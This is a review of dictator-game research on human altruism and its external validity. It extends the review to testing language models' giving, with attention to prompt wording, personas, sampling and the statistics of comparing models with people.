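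Delton and his colleagues gave their simulated agents a tendency to help but no desires. Their simulation therefore fits equally well with a dictator who feels for the recipient, one who dreads the recipient's bad opinion, and one who vaguely hopes for a favour in return. Only the first shows non-reciprocal concern. To distinguish the first from the other two, we need experiments that let people satisfy one desire without satisfying the others, as the exit and the fixed donation do.

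### Empathy and easy escape

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades on such experiments, usually with a person who was visibly suffering. In one published in 1981, he and his colleagues showed women at the University of Kansas a recording of another student, Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks and finding them hard to bear. Elaine was acting, but the women believed they were watching her live. The experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

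Some observers knew they had already watched as much as they had agreed to and could leave if they refused to help. Others would have to watch the rest of the shocks. The researchers also varied how much empathy observers were likely to feel by describing Elaine's values and interests as similar to or different from the observer's own. An observer who mainly wants to end her own discomfort can do so by leaving, so she should help less when leaving is easy, but leaving achieves nothing for an observer who wants Elaine's suffering to stop.

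| How the researchers described Elaine | Agreed to take her place when they could leave | Agreed when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Like the observer | 91% | 82% |

Observers who had little in common with Elaine mostly left if they could, while those who resembled her stayed to help. Each percentage comes from only 11 women, but Batson obtained a similar pattern in a second experiment that varied empathy in a different way.

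A dictator who can give up $1 to exit quietly is in much the same position as an observer who can leave. She usually knows even less about the recipient than the observers knew about Elaine in the version where Elaine was unlike them, and the recipient, unlike Elaine, isn't suffering. Many dictators may therefore exit because they feel little for this particular recipient, not because they are incapable of wanting to help anyone for that person's sake.

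The main objection to Batson's reading is that leaving the room doesn't end the discomfort. An observer who identifies with Elaine may expect to feel guilty all evening if she leaves, and may take the shocks to avoid that guilt. Being able to leave easily would then give her no relief from the guilt, and the 91% who helped would be as self-interested as the 18%.

Batson and colleagues replied in 1988 with experiments that gave some participants a good excuse for refusing to help, such as seeing that most people asked before them had refused. People who help in order to avoid guilt should help less when an excuse makes refusing feel less guilty. Participants who felt little empathy did help less when they had an excuse, but those who felt a lot helped at about the same rate with or without one.

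Another of the 1988 experiments resembles the fixed-donation test. Participants expected to have a chance to spare someone electric shocks, and some then learned that the person would escape the shocks without their help. Empathic participants' mood improved about as much at this news as when they spared the person themselves. If empathic people help for the satisfaction of having done it themselves, the news should have disappointed them.

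## Checking laboratory giving against behaviour outside the laboratory

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. If a dictator's gift reflects a lasting concern for other people, those who give more in the laboratory should also help more elsewhere. To check this, researchers measure each person's gift, offer the same people a chance to help someone who can't repay them, and correlate the two. A correlation of 1 means the gift predicts the help perfectly, and 0 means the gift doesn't predict the help at all.

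If participants connect the request for help with the experiment, they may repeat their earlier behaviour just to look consistent. Researchers therefore usually wait a few days and have a stranger make the request. Some also include people who never played the game, in case playing it changes what people do later.

### Five requests outside a laboratory

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015) reports the most thorough check of this kind. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez invited 363 people to the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about their past good deeds. On the second, they played several games, including a dictator game with £10 to divide. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30, partly in coins. On the way out, each met an assistant who made one of five requests.

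| Request | People | Share who helped | Correlation with dictator giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.25 |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.20 |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% | −0.05 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so each comparison could easily have missed a modest link. Combining the three requests for money gives a stronger test. About 180 people faced one of them, and the correlation was −0.06, which is hard to reconcile with a true correlation much above 0.1. The other games were no better at predicting responses to the requests. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that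 only one of the 40 correlations between games and requests was significant, and none was after correcting for the number of tests.

Dictators who gave more also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.48) and returned more money to a player who had trusted them with some (0.50), so the gifts were not simply random. People played the games fairly consistently, but that consistency did not carry over to the requests outside the laboratory.

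But responses to the requests could also reflect motives other than concern. Participants may have donated to the laboratory to thank it for the £30 it had just paid them, or because they felt awkward refusing someone standing in front of them with two boxes.

The journal version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that the meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.14 between games and field behaviour, and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find a link than studies that don't.

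Some of the studies are hard to interpret. In one that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez review, dictator giving in Vermont was related to whether people were volunteer firefighters and to how many hours of training they reported, but not to how often the firefighters turned out for calls.

### How noise hides a link

Two things can be strongly linked but show only a weak correlation if they are measured poorly. How much someone gives on a given day depends partly on how generous she usually is and partly on passing circumstances, such as her mood or a misread instruction. The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, cite reliabilities for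 economic games of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks and 0.36 over 124 days.

If the noise in the gift has nothing to do with the noise in the helping, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Noise of this kind spreads out both gifts and helping without making them rise or fall together. A correlation is the shared movement divided by the spread, so the noise brings it closer to zero.

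Suppose the true correlation between generosity in the game and general helpfulness is 0.5. The game has a reliability of 0.6. A single helpful act has a reliability of perhaps 0.2, because it depends so much on whether the person is in a hurry or likes the cause. The researcher will then observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or 0.17. The average correlation in the meta-analysis is close to this, so the true link could be much stronger than that average suggests.

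A researcher who knows the reliabilities can reverse the calculation and divide 0.17 by 0.35 to recover a true correlation of about 0.5. But the result depends heavily on the reliabilities. If she assumed that a single act had a reliability of 0.05, 0.17 would become a perfect correlation of 1. The correction also cannot make a negative correlation positive, so the −0.06 for donations in London would stay negative whatever reliabilities she assumed.

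It is safer to reduce the noise by measuring more often. If one measurement has reliability *r*, the average of *k* measurements has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In our example, using seven rounds of the game raises the reliability of the giving measure from 0.6 to 0.91, and using fourteen helpful acts raises the reliability of the helping measure from 0.2 to 0.78. The researcher would now observe a correlation of 0.42, although people's behaviour is no more consistent than before.

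Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tested whether less noisy measurement helps games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Participants played three games on seven occasions and, for 14 days, reconstructed what they had done each day, including any helpful acts. The games predicted single acts poorly, but prediction improved greatly as the researchers combined more rounds and more acts. Statistical corrections for the remaining noise strengthened the link further.

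This is the best evidence that the games measure something lasting. Its weakness is that the participants reported their own good deeds, and someone who likes to think of herself as generous may both give more and remember more good deeds. Binder and colleagues show how far self-description might account for such a link. In their studies, dictator giving correlated at 0.27 with a questionnaire about helping others, even though 1,594 of the 1,843 people who played knew that the other players did not exist. Those people's gifts could not have shown concern for an actual recipient.

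Averaging across games can also change what a researcher measures. In *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2022), the average correlation between choices in five cooperation games was 0.31. Adding the dictator and ultimatum games lowered it to 0.22. People may cooperate because they expect others to do the same, so a score that combines several games may predict everyday helpfulness better but measure non-reciprocal concern less well. Repeating the dictator game alone avoids this problem, but people tend to give less as they get used to it.

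### Making the game more like the field

Researchers can also strengthen the link between giving in the game and behaviour outside the laboratory by making the game resemble the behaviour they want to predict. In *Bridging the gap*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez had students play one or two of four versions of the game. A few days later, the students collected €15 for taking part and walked past a woman raising money for charity. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

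| Version of the game | Correlation with donation to the collector | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall, another student receives | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Windfall, a charity receives | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earned money, a charity receives | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earned money, a charity receives, a collector asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Laboratory giving matched behaviour outside the laboratory much more closely when students had to earn the money. Naming a charity as the recipient did not improve the match by itself. Students who later gave the collector nothing had given the charity an average of €1.96 out of a €5 windfall.

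A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate decisions, but the last version of the game was nearly identical to the situation it predicted. In both, a woman with a bucket asked students for a donation just after they had been paid. The result shows that people respond to charity collectors in a consistent way, whether out of concern, habit or embarrassment. It doesn't show a general wish to help, since the same gifts barely predicted who would look into volunteering.

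The two field behaviours were also unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people. If each had reflected general helpfulness with the reliability of 0.2 assumed above, the correlation should have been about 0.2. Either single acts reflect a person's character even less reliably than that, or giving money and giving time depend on different things. In either case, the failure to predict them can't be attributed to the dictator game alone.

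### When people don't know they are in a study

Everyone in these studies knew that the game was part of an experiment. A field version that participants don't know is an experiment removes most experimenter demand. Winking and Mizer ran one at bus stops in Las Vegas, reported in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013). An actor who pretended to be leaving town gave casino chips to a person waiting near a second actor, who posed as a stranger. Nobody shared the chips, even when the first actor mentioned that they could, but people who were told that it was an experiment did share.

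This experiment is strong evidence that laboratory giving rates don't predict how often people share windfalls in the street, but weaker evidence that people don't care about others. The stranger at the bus stop had no obvious need, and offering casino chips to someone you don't know is odd. The experiment removed the laboratory's hint that people should give, but it also put them in a situation where hardly anyone would expect a gift.

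In *From the lab to the field* (2014), by contrast, Stoop found that people were about as generous outside the laboratory as in a matching laboratory game. Those outside received transparent envelopes containing money for somebody else, which they could pass on or keep, while those in the laboratory knew they were taking part in a game. Stoop compared different groups, so his results show similar average behaviour, not that the same individuals were generous in both places.

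Ownership probably explains much of the contrast with Las Vegas, where the chips belonged to the person holding them. The money in the envelope belonged to someone else, so keeping it was closer to taking than to not giving, and many dictators who would not give are still reluctant to take.

In *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, Franzen and Pointner (2013) compared the same people's behaviour inside and outside the laboratory. Students in Cologne and Bern who had played the dictator game later received a letter meant for somebody else, and the researchers recorded whether they returned it. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez describe the link between dictator giving and returning the letter as "some, but weak". The two samples had only 27 and 75 students, so a correlation would have had to reach about 0.38 and 0.23 respectively to be significant.

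### Is returning a wallet a sign of concern?

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, reports the largest experiment with lost property. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and contained business cards with the owner's email address. The researchers recorded whether the employee who received the wallet contacted the owner.

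Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also used wallets containing about $94, employees reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with about $13 and 72% of those with about $94. A selfish employee should have been least likely to report the wallets with the most money. Concern for the owner could explain the increase, since the owner loses more when there is more money in the wallet. Honesty could also explain it, because keeping $94 feels more like theft than ignoring a few business cards.

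To separate concern for the owner from the wish to avoid stealing, the researchers left the key out of some wallets. A key is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else, so leaving it out should make employees who care about the owner less likely to report the wallet, but should not affect those who only want to avoid stealing. Reporting was about nine percentage points lower without the key. This suggests that some employees acted out of concern for the owner, but that most of those who reported a wallet with a key would have reported it without one.

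Either honesty or concern for others can exist without the other. A person may return a wallet to someone she dislikes because it isn't hers, and an honest dictator may keep all $10 because the rules allow it. A correlation between dictator giving and returned letters could therefore come from respect for norms, and the absence of a correlation would not prove that the game fails to measure concern.

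### What the game can do without resembling daily life

Defenders of economic games argue that the games are useful because they differ from daily life. According to *Preferences and constraints* (Pisor, Gervais and colleagues, 2020), observation shows what people do when they have nothing to spare or when relatives expect a share. A private game played with money from the experimenter loosens those constraints and shows what people would do if they could.

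An experiment can also create encounters that an observer would rarely see. The Tsimane' of Bolivia seldom meet members of other ethnic groups, so researchers gave them coins to divide among strangers shown in photographs. Participants were 60% less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they thought had good access to markets. Many said they preferred to give to people in greater need. Researchers could not have learned of that preference by observing the Tsimane's infrequent contact with other groups.

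This defence works well for comparisons between versions of a game. The drop in giving when List let dictators take money is evidence against fixed preferences, however those students behave outside the laboratory. Noise also matters less in these comparisons. A bad mood can ruin a prediction about one student, but moods largely cancel out when a researcher compares the averages of large groups.

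The argument that dictator games were never meant to predict behaviour outside the laboratory does not protect a researcher who uses gifts to rank individuals by kindness or to forecast donations, and many researchers do want their results to apply outside the laboratory. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed papers in leading economics journals that used such games without field data. Of those with dictator games, 78% mentioned real settings to which the results might apply, such as charity, health care or bargaining between couples. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also point out that researchers can easily explain any result after the fact. If a game fails to predict some behaviour, they can say that it was never meant to, and if it succeeds, they can find an analogy. To avoid this, they need to name in advance the behaviour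 that the game should predict.

The defence also does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait its users claim it measures. A game may accurately show what someone prefers to do with $10 in private without showing why. Anyone who uses choices in a game to predict how a student or a language model will behave elsewhere needs evidence from that kind of situation.

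## Running the game with a language model

Running the dictator game with a language model takes seconds and needs no recipient. A program sends the model a description of the game, reads an amount from the reply, and can repeat this any number of times, each in a fresh conversation. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of tests based on behavioural science, uses a typical version. The whole system prompt is "You are a player who is playing an economics game." The user message is an instruction to divide $100 with another player, who simply receives whatever the model chooses, and to put the amount in square brackets.

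Even in this short prompt, the tester has chosen to make the model a player rather than an assistant, tell it that this is a game, use dollars, and ask for a number without an explanation. Changing details like these can change how much a model gives.

### Assistants, personas and system prompts

A persona is a character that the tester tells the model to play, such as a 40-year-old nurse. Personas make sense when a researcher wants models to stand in for human participants, and Ma used them in a 2024 experiment in which models could also take money. But the experiment then measures how a model portrays a nurse, which may differ from how it acts as an assistant handling someone's money.

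Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave personas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in four games, including the dictator game. The personas significantly changed the answers in 36% of comparisons. Occupation had a significant effect more often than gender, age, education or ethnicity. The researchers recommend leaving personas out unless the study is about them.

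A model without a persona usually still has a system prompt. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt's effect on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers wrote ten neutral wordings of the game and used each ten times, for up to 100 replies per model in each condition. By default, the model was "a helpful assistant" with $10 to divide. The researchers then varied the system prompt, the amount or the unit, one at a time.

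Most models usually split the money evenly in every condition. When they split it unevenly, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others.

Short system prompts had little effect on giving, but some of the longer prompts that companies write for their chat products changed it. DeepSeek's prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had little effect on any of them. The same model may therefore give different amounts in different products, so a tester who wants to predict how a particular product will behave should use its system prompt.

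Gemini also gave far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". It gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people give a slightly smaller share. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split throughout. Each model converted its own free-form replies into numbers, so some odd results could be errors in that conversion.

### Wording and the form of the answer

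Ten wordings of the game may be too few. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) produced 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. They tested GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models. They used some of the descriptions to fit a simple rule that predicts a model's choice from the sums at stake. They then compared this rule's predictions for a new description with those of a rule fitted to that description alone.

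Their measure of the gap between the two rules runs from 0, when the rules match, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries and 0.53 for the dictator game, which tied with one other game for the largest gap. A rule about a model's giving, learned from a few prompts, may therefore fail on a new prompt. Because the measure captures the worst case, it does not show how many dollars the wording added or removed.

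Many testers ask for only a number because a program can read it easily. Others ask the model to reason first, which can change the number because the model computes its answer from all the preceding text, including its own reasoning. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) found that eight older GPT, Llama and Mistral models made more generous choices when their reasoning mentioned fairness or altruism and less generous ones when it mentioned self-interest. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning first reduced the effect of wording in most games but slightly increased it in the dictator game.

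Changes to the prompt can have large effects in other games. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate by 58 points.

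Testers also disagree about whether to list the possible answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) shows the model every whole-dollar amount it may give. Wang and colleagues recommend an open question instead, because listing 21 amounts significantly changed 11 of the 20 decisions they examined (five for each of four models). Testers should run both versions if possible and report any difference.

### With and without a veto

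A tester can compare a model's dictator gifts with its ultimatum offers, as Forsythe and colleagues did with people. The comparison helps to show whether the model is responding to the rules at all. Someone who always splits evenly will offer the same in both games, but none of the usual motives for giving is a reason to give more in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten models and stakes of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 Indian rupees. They collected up to 300 replies from each model for each game and stake. The table shows simple averages across the five stakes.

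| Model | Tested | Average gift as dictator | Average ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | February–May 2025 | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | February 2025 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 34% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025–January 2026 | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | February–May 2025 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | February–May 2025 | 46% | 35% |
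| Gemini 1.5 Pro | March 2025 | 7% | 2% |
| Kimi K1.5 | February 2025 | 35% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 41% | 37% |

The study calls two of these models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the version codes it lists belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the table uses those names.

Only the first five models offered more when the recipient could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not do so at the highest stake. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. The other five models gave more, on average, to a recipient who could not refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. If so, GPT-4's 49% is weak evidence about its regard for the recipient, because the model may have been answering a general question about sharing money.

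Another possible explanation is the wording of the instructions. The researchers took them from a 2011 experiment in India by Andersen and colleagues, who had worded them to encourage low offers. Both versions state that the proposer earns most by offering the minimum, but the ultimatum version includes a longer argument for this, which explains that a responder who wants money should accept any offer. A model that follows advice in its prompt could offer less in the ultimatum game because that prompt contains more advice to do so.

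The same advice makes DeepSeek-R1's near-zero gifts hard to interpret. In one ultimatum reply, the model's written reasoning describes the instructions as nudging it towards an offer of 1 rupee and mentions how much people offer in real experiments. People responded to the advice too, with Andersen's participants offering an average of 19%, about half the usual amount. Nobody has reported how much people give as dictators under the adapted instructions, so Engel's average of 28% is not a fair benchmark for the gifts in the table.

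The prompts also told the models to respond "as if you are human". Repeating that instruction just before the answer in the ultimatum game raised offers by an estimated 21 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30 points for Kimi K1.5, but lowered them by 7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Changing the stakes also had strange effects. GPT-5 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. A person might become less generous as the stakes rise, but an ordinary preference would not produce a fall and then a full recovery. All these changes are statistically significant, but with 300 replies that shows only that the prompts reliably produced different answers.

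Bin Tareaf tested more directly whether models respond to payoffs, using 12 small open-weight models. As ultimatum responders, they received a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Rejection gave the responder nothing in one version and 40 points in the other, where a responder maximizing its points should have rejected every offer below 40. Only a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did this consistently. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejection would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was near the level at which people typically reject offers in the ordinary game.

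### Offers of more than half

Some models are far more generous in the ultimatum game than people. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig 2026, Becker Friedman Institute, University of Chicago) tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The average offer was 8% of the stake for GPT-5 mini, 23% for Gemma 3 27B, 33% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 44% for Llama 3.3 70B, 62% for Mistral 7B and 68% for Llama 3.2 3B.

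The models' explanations mostly presented generosity as a way to avoid rejection, so an offer of 68% isn't clear evidence of kindness. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI system $9 so that it would be likely to accept. When Araujo and Uhlig asked the models for the lowest share they would accept as responders, Mistral's answers averaged 47% and Llama 3.2's 36%, well below what each had offered.

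The researchers warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its offer. They suspect that training on human ratings has made some models too accommodating, though they did not test this. A dictator game with the same models and stakes would show which of the generous offers the models would still make when nobody can reject them.

The model's offers also depended on whose money it was dividing. With $10 and an AI responder, Llama 3.3 70B offered an estimated 92% when playing for itself, but recommended offering about 20% when advising a person. A tester who used only the first prompt would call the model extremely generous, even though its advice to a user would be fairly stingy.

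### Why 100 replies are not 100 people

Polachek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the dictator 300 times at each stake. It gave exactly half of 20 rupees every time, and exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees every time. It gave an average of 35% of 20,000 rupees, but the reported spread is what we would expect if it gave 20% in half its replies and 50% in the other half. The researchers used two prompts at each stake, one in which the model already had 493 rupees and one in which it had nothing, so the 300 replies at 20,000 rupees may contain only two different answers, one for each prompt.

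A hundred human dictators give different amounts because they have different characters, histories and views about fairness. A hundred replies from one model all come from the same trained program, and they differ only because the program picks its words partly at random. The tester can control how random those picks are with a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a score *z*, and the probability of choosing option *i* is

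p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all the options)

where T is the temperature. Suppose a model answers "5" with probability 90% and "4" with probability 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of "5" rises to 99%, and at 2 it falls to 75%. At 0, the model always chooses the likeliest option. The spread of the replies thus depends partly on a number the tester chose, and we can't read it as disagreement among individuals.

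When a model answers without reasoning, repeated sampling only estimates probabilities the model has already computed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which tested models in June 2026, reads these probabilities directly when the provider reveals them and otherwise estimates them by repeated sampling.

Treating each reply as a separate person also makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose a tester runs a $10 game with ten wordings, ten times each. Five wordings always produce a gift of $5, and the other five always produce $2, so the average is $3.50. If she counts 100 independent observations, the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the average, is about 15 cents. But the repeats added no information because each wording always produced the same gift, so she has only ten independent observations and a standard error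 of about 50 cents.

In general, with *k* wordings and *m* replies to each,

variance of the average = B/k + W/(km)

where B is the variance between wordings and W is the variance among replies to the same wording. For a fixed number of replies, using more wordings reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Fifty wordings with two replies each are therefore better than ten wordings with ten. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 replies to each prompt and cut this to 50 because the replies varied so little.

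The average describes only one model, however precise it is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates for 25 models, ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, and even the models in that sample are not independent, because companies train them on much of the same text.

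### Comparing models with people

More than a third of the people in Engel's data gave nothing, and the rest gave widely varying amounts. Models tend to produce only one or two answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 in all 100 dictator-game replies. Across the study's five decisions, the standard deviation averaged 23% of the possible range for people, 5% for GPT-4o and 3% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 8B nearly matched people at 22%, but its spread came from random sampling, not from differences between people.

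A model can match the typical human gift without matching how much human gifts vary. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models could share 30 cents with one of two described people. The median human gift was nothing to one and 15 cents to the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave exactly those amounts every time, whereas the human gifts to the two people overlapped considerably.

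Wang and colleagues ran a kind of Turing test, which GPT-4o passed. They repeatedly drew one answer from the model and one from a person, then calculated which was more likely to have come from a person. A model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose this comparison, so the test can't detect its lack of variation.

Averaging across models can also make them look more like people than they are individually. The ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested gave about 25% on average as dictators, close to Engel's 28% for people, but individual models' averages ranged from 0% to 49%. Bin Tareaf compared each of 12 models with the 28% figure, and none came reliably within five percentage points of it.

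### Replies without a usable answer

Sometimes a model replies that an AI system cannot own money, or writes an essay without naming an amount. Einwiller and colleagues removed such replies, and Wang and colleagues replaced them until they had 100 valid answers. Both practices are common, but they can hide how much the average gift depends on the missing replies. As dictator with 2,000 rupees, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 181 usable replies out of 300, with an average gift of 20%. The average would have been 12% if all the missing replies had been gifts of nothing, and 51% if they had all been gifts of the full amount.

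Wang and colleagues advise testers to report the share of invalid answers, which only four of the 12 published studies they reviewed had done. Reporting refusals separately from formatting errors would also help, since a model that declines to keep money for itself has given a different kind of answer from one that leaves out the required brackets.

They also advise using the provider's default temperature, fixing the random seed where possible, checking that the model understands complicated rules, and asking multiple questions one at a time. They suggest describing the payments as one would to people so that the results can be compared, although nobody can pay a model.

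### Newer models

Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and its successor Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. A tester should record the exact version code and the date, since a provider can change a model without changing its name.

Tests of models from 2026 have mostly used other tasks. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models whether to give or keep in short donation stories. The researchers first adjusted the wording for each model so that it would sometimes give and sometimes keep. This makes it easier to see how a model responds to changes in the story, but because of this adjustment, the results can't be used to rank the models by generosity.

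*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used survey questions about motives to test Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. Three of the models answered without reasoning first, but users cannot turn off reasoning in Opus 5.5. If a tester ran the dictator game with the same settings and Opus gave a different amount from the others, she could not tell whether the model or the reasoning was responsible unless she also let the others reason.

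## Repeating the human controls on language models

Experiments with people were most informative when researchers changed one feature of the game and compared the gifts. The same method suits language models, because the amount a model gives depends so heavily on the prompt that a single giving rate means little. If a model gives because it puts a steady weight on the recipient's welfare, it should not stop giving when it can also take from the recipient, or give more when the two players will meet later.

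### Taking money and meeting the recipient

Ma (2026) made both changes in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, using models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and nine open-weight models played 10,000 games each, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 served as a further check. In every game, the model played a random persona with an age, job, income and personality type. Both players started with the same sum, and the dictator received an extra $10 to $100. In some games the dictator could only give away this extra money, and in others the dictator could also take money from the recipient. The recipient was a stranger the dictator would never deal with again, a stranger the dictator would meet after the game, or a friend.

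| Change to the game | Effect seen in people | Models with a significant effect in that direction | Models without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator may also take | Lower transfers | 8 of 11 | Gemma 2 9B and 27B, Phi-3 3.8B |
| The players will meet afterwards | Higher transfers | 9 of 11 | Phi-3 3.8B, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| The recipient is a friend | Higher transfers | 7 of 11 | GPT-4o, Phi-3 3.8B and 14B, Qwen 2.5 7B |

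Most of the models moved in the same direction as people, but GPT-4o and Phi-3 14B did so in an odd way. They gave more to a stranger they would meet than to one they wouldn't, but they didn't give significantly more to a friend than to the stranger they wouldn't meet. Neither concern nor reputation explains this pattern, since a friend is someone the dictator presumably likes and will see again.

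Ma kept only the games in which the model correctly calculated what both players would end up with. This left 9,633 games for Llama 3.1 70B but only 773 for Phi-3 3.8B and 535 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the analysis may have missed some effects in those two models for lack of usable data. Dropping the errors could also distort the results for taking, because if a model makes more mistakes with negative transfers, a larger share of the games in which it took money will be discarded.

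The personas make the results harder to interpret. A model may give more before a meeting only because it predicts that its character would. Ma also ran games in which the models predicted what a person with a given background would do, and the results closely resembled those of the games the models played themselves. The models may have been making much the same prediction in both cases.

### What the average leaves out

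The average transfer can fall even if models give just as often. Suppose a model gives half of the extra money in 50 games and nothing in another 50, for an average of 25%. When it is also allowed to take money from the other player, it still gives half in the first 50 games but takes the same amount in the other 50, which brings the average to zero.

This example is plausible because most of Ma's models mainly gave either nothing or half. A fixed preference over final payoffs also predicts the pattern in the example. List's result was a problem for such preferences because far fewer dictators gave anything. The main text of Ma's article reports how the average transfer changed, but not the share of games in which the model still gave something. The finding that 8 of 11 models transferred less therefore fits both a fixed preference and a norm that changes with the action set. Ma based the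 instructions on those of Cappelen and colleagues, so counting the positive transfers under each rule would allow a direct comparison with their Danish adults.

### Advising, playing and sharing with the user

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) varied the model's role instead. They used three prompts to ask ten open-weight models what share of a pot of money to offer. In the first, the model advised "Player A" on what to offer "Player B". In the second, the model was Player A. In the third, the user described a pot to be divided "between us", so the model was the dictator and the user was the recipient. The table shows the estimated offers when the prompt did not ask for an explanation.

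| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
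| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 54% | 51% |

As Player A, eight of the ten models offered close to half the pot, while Gemma 3 offered nothing under any prompt. The size of the pot made little difference. Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommended giving almost nothing as advisers but offered about half as players. Cook and colleagues suggest that a model's role may strongly influence its behavior.

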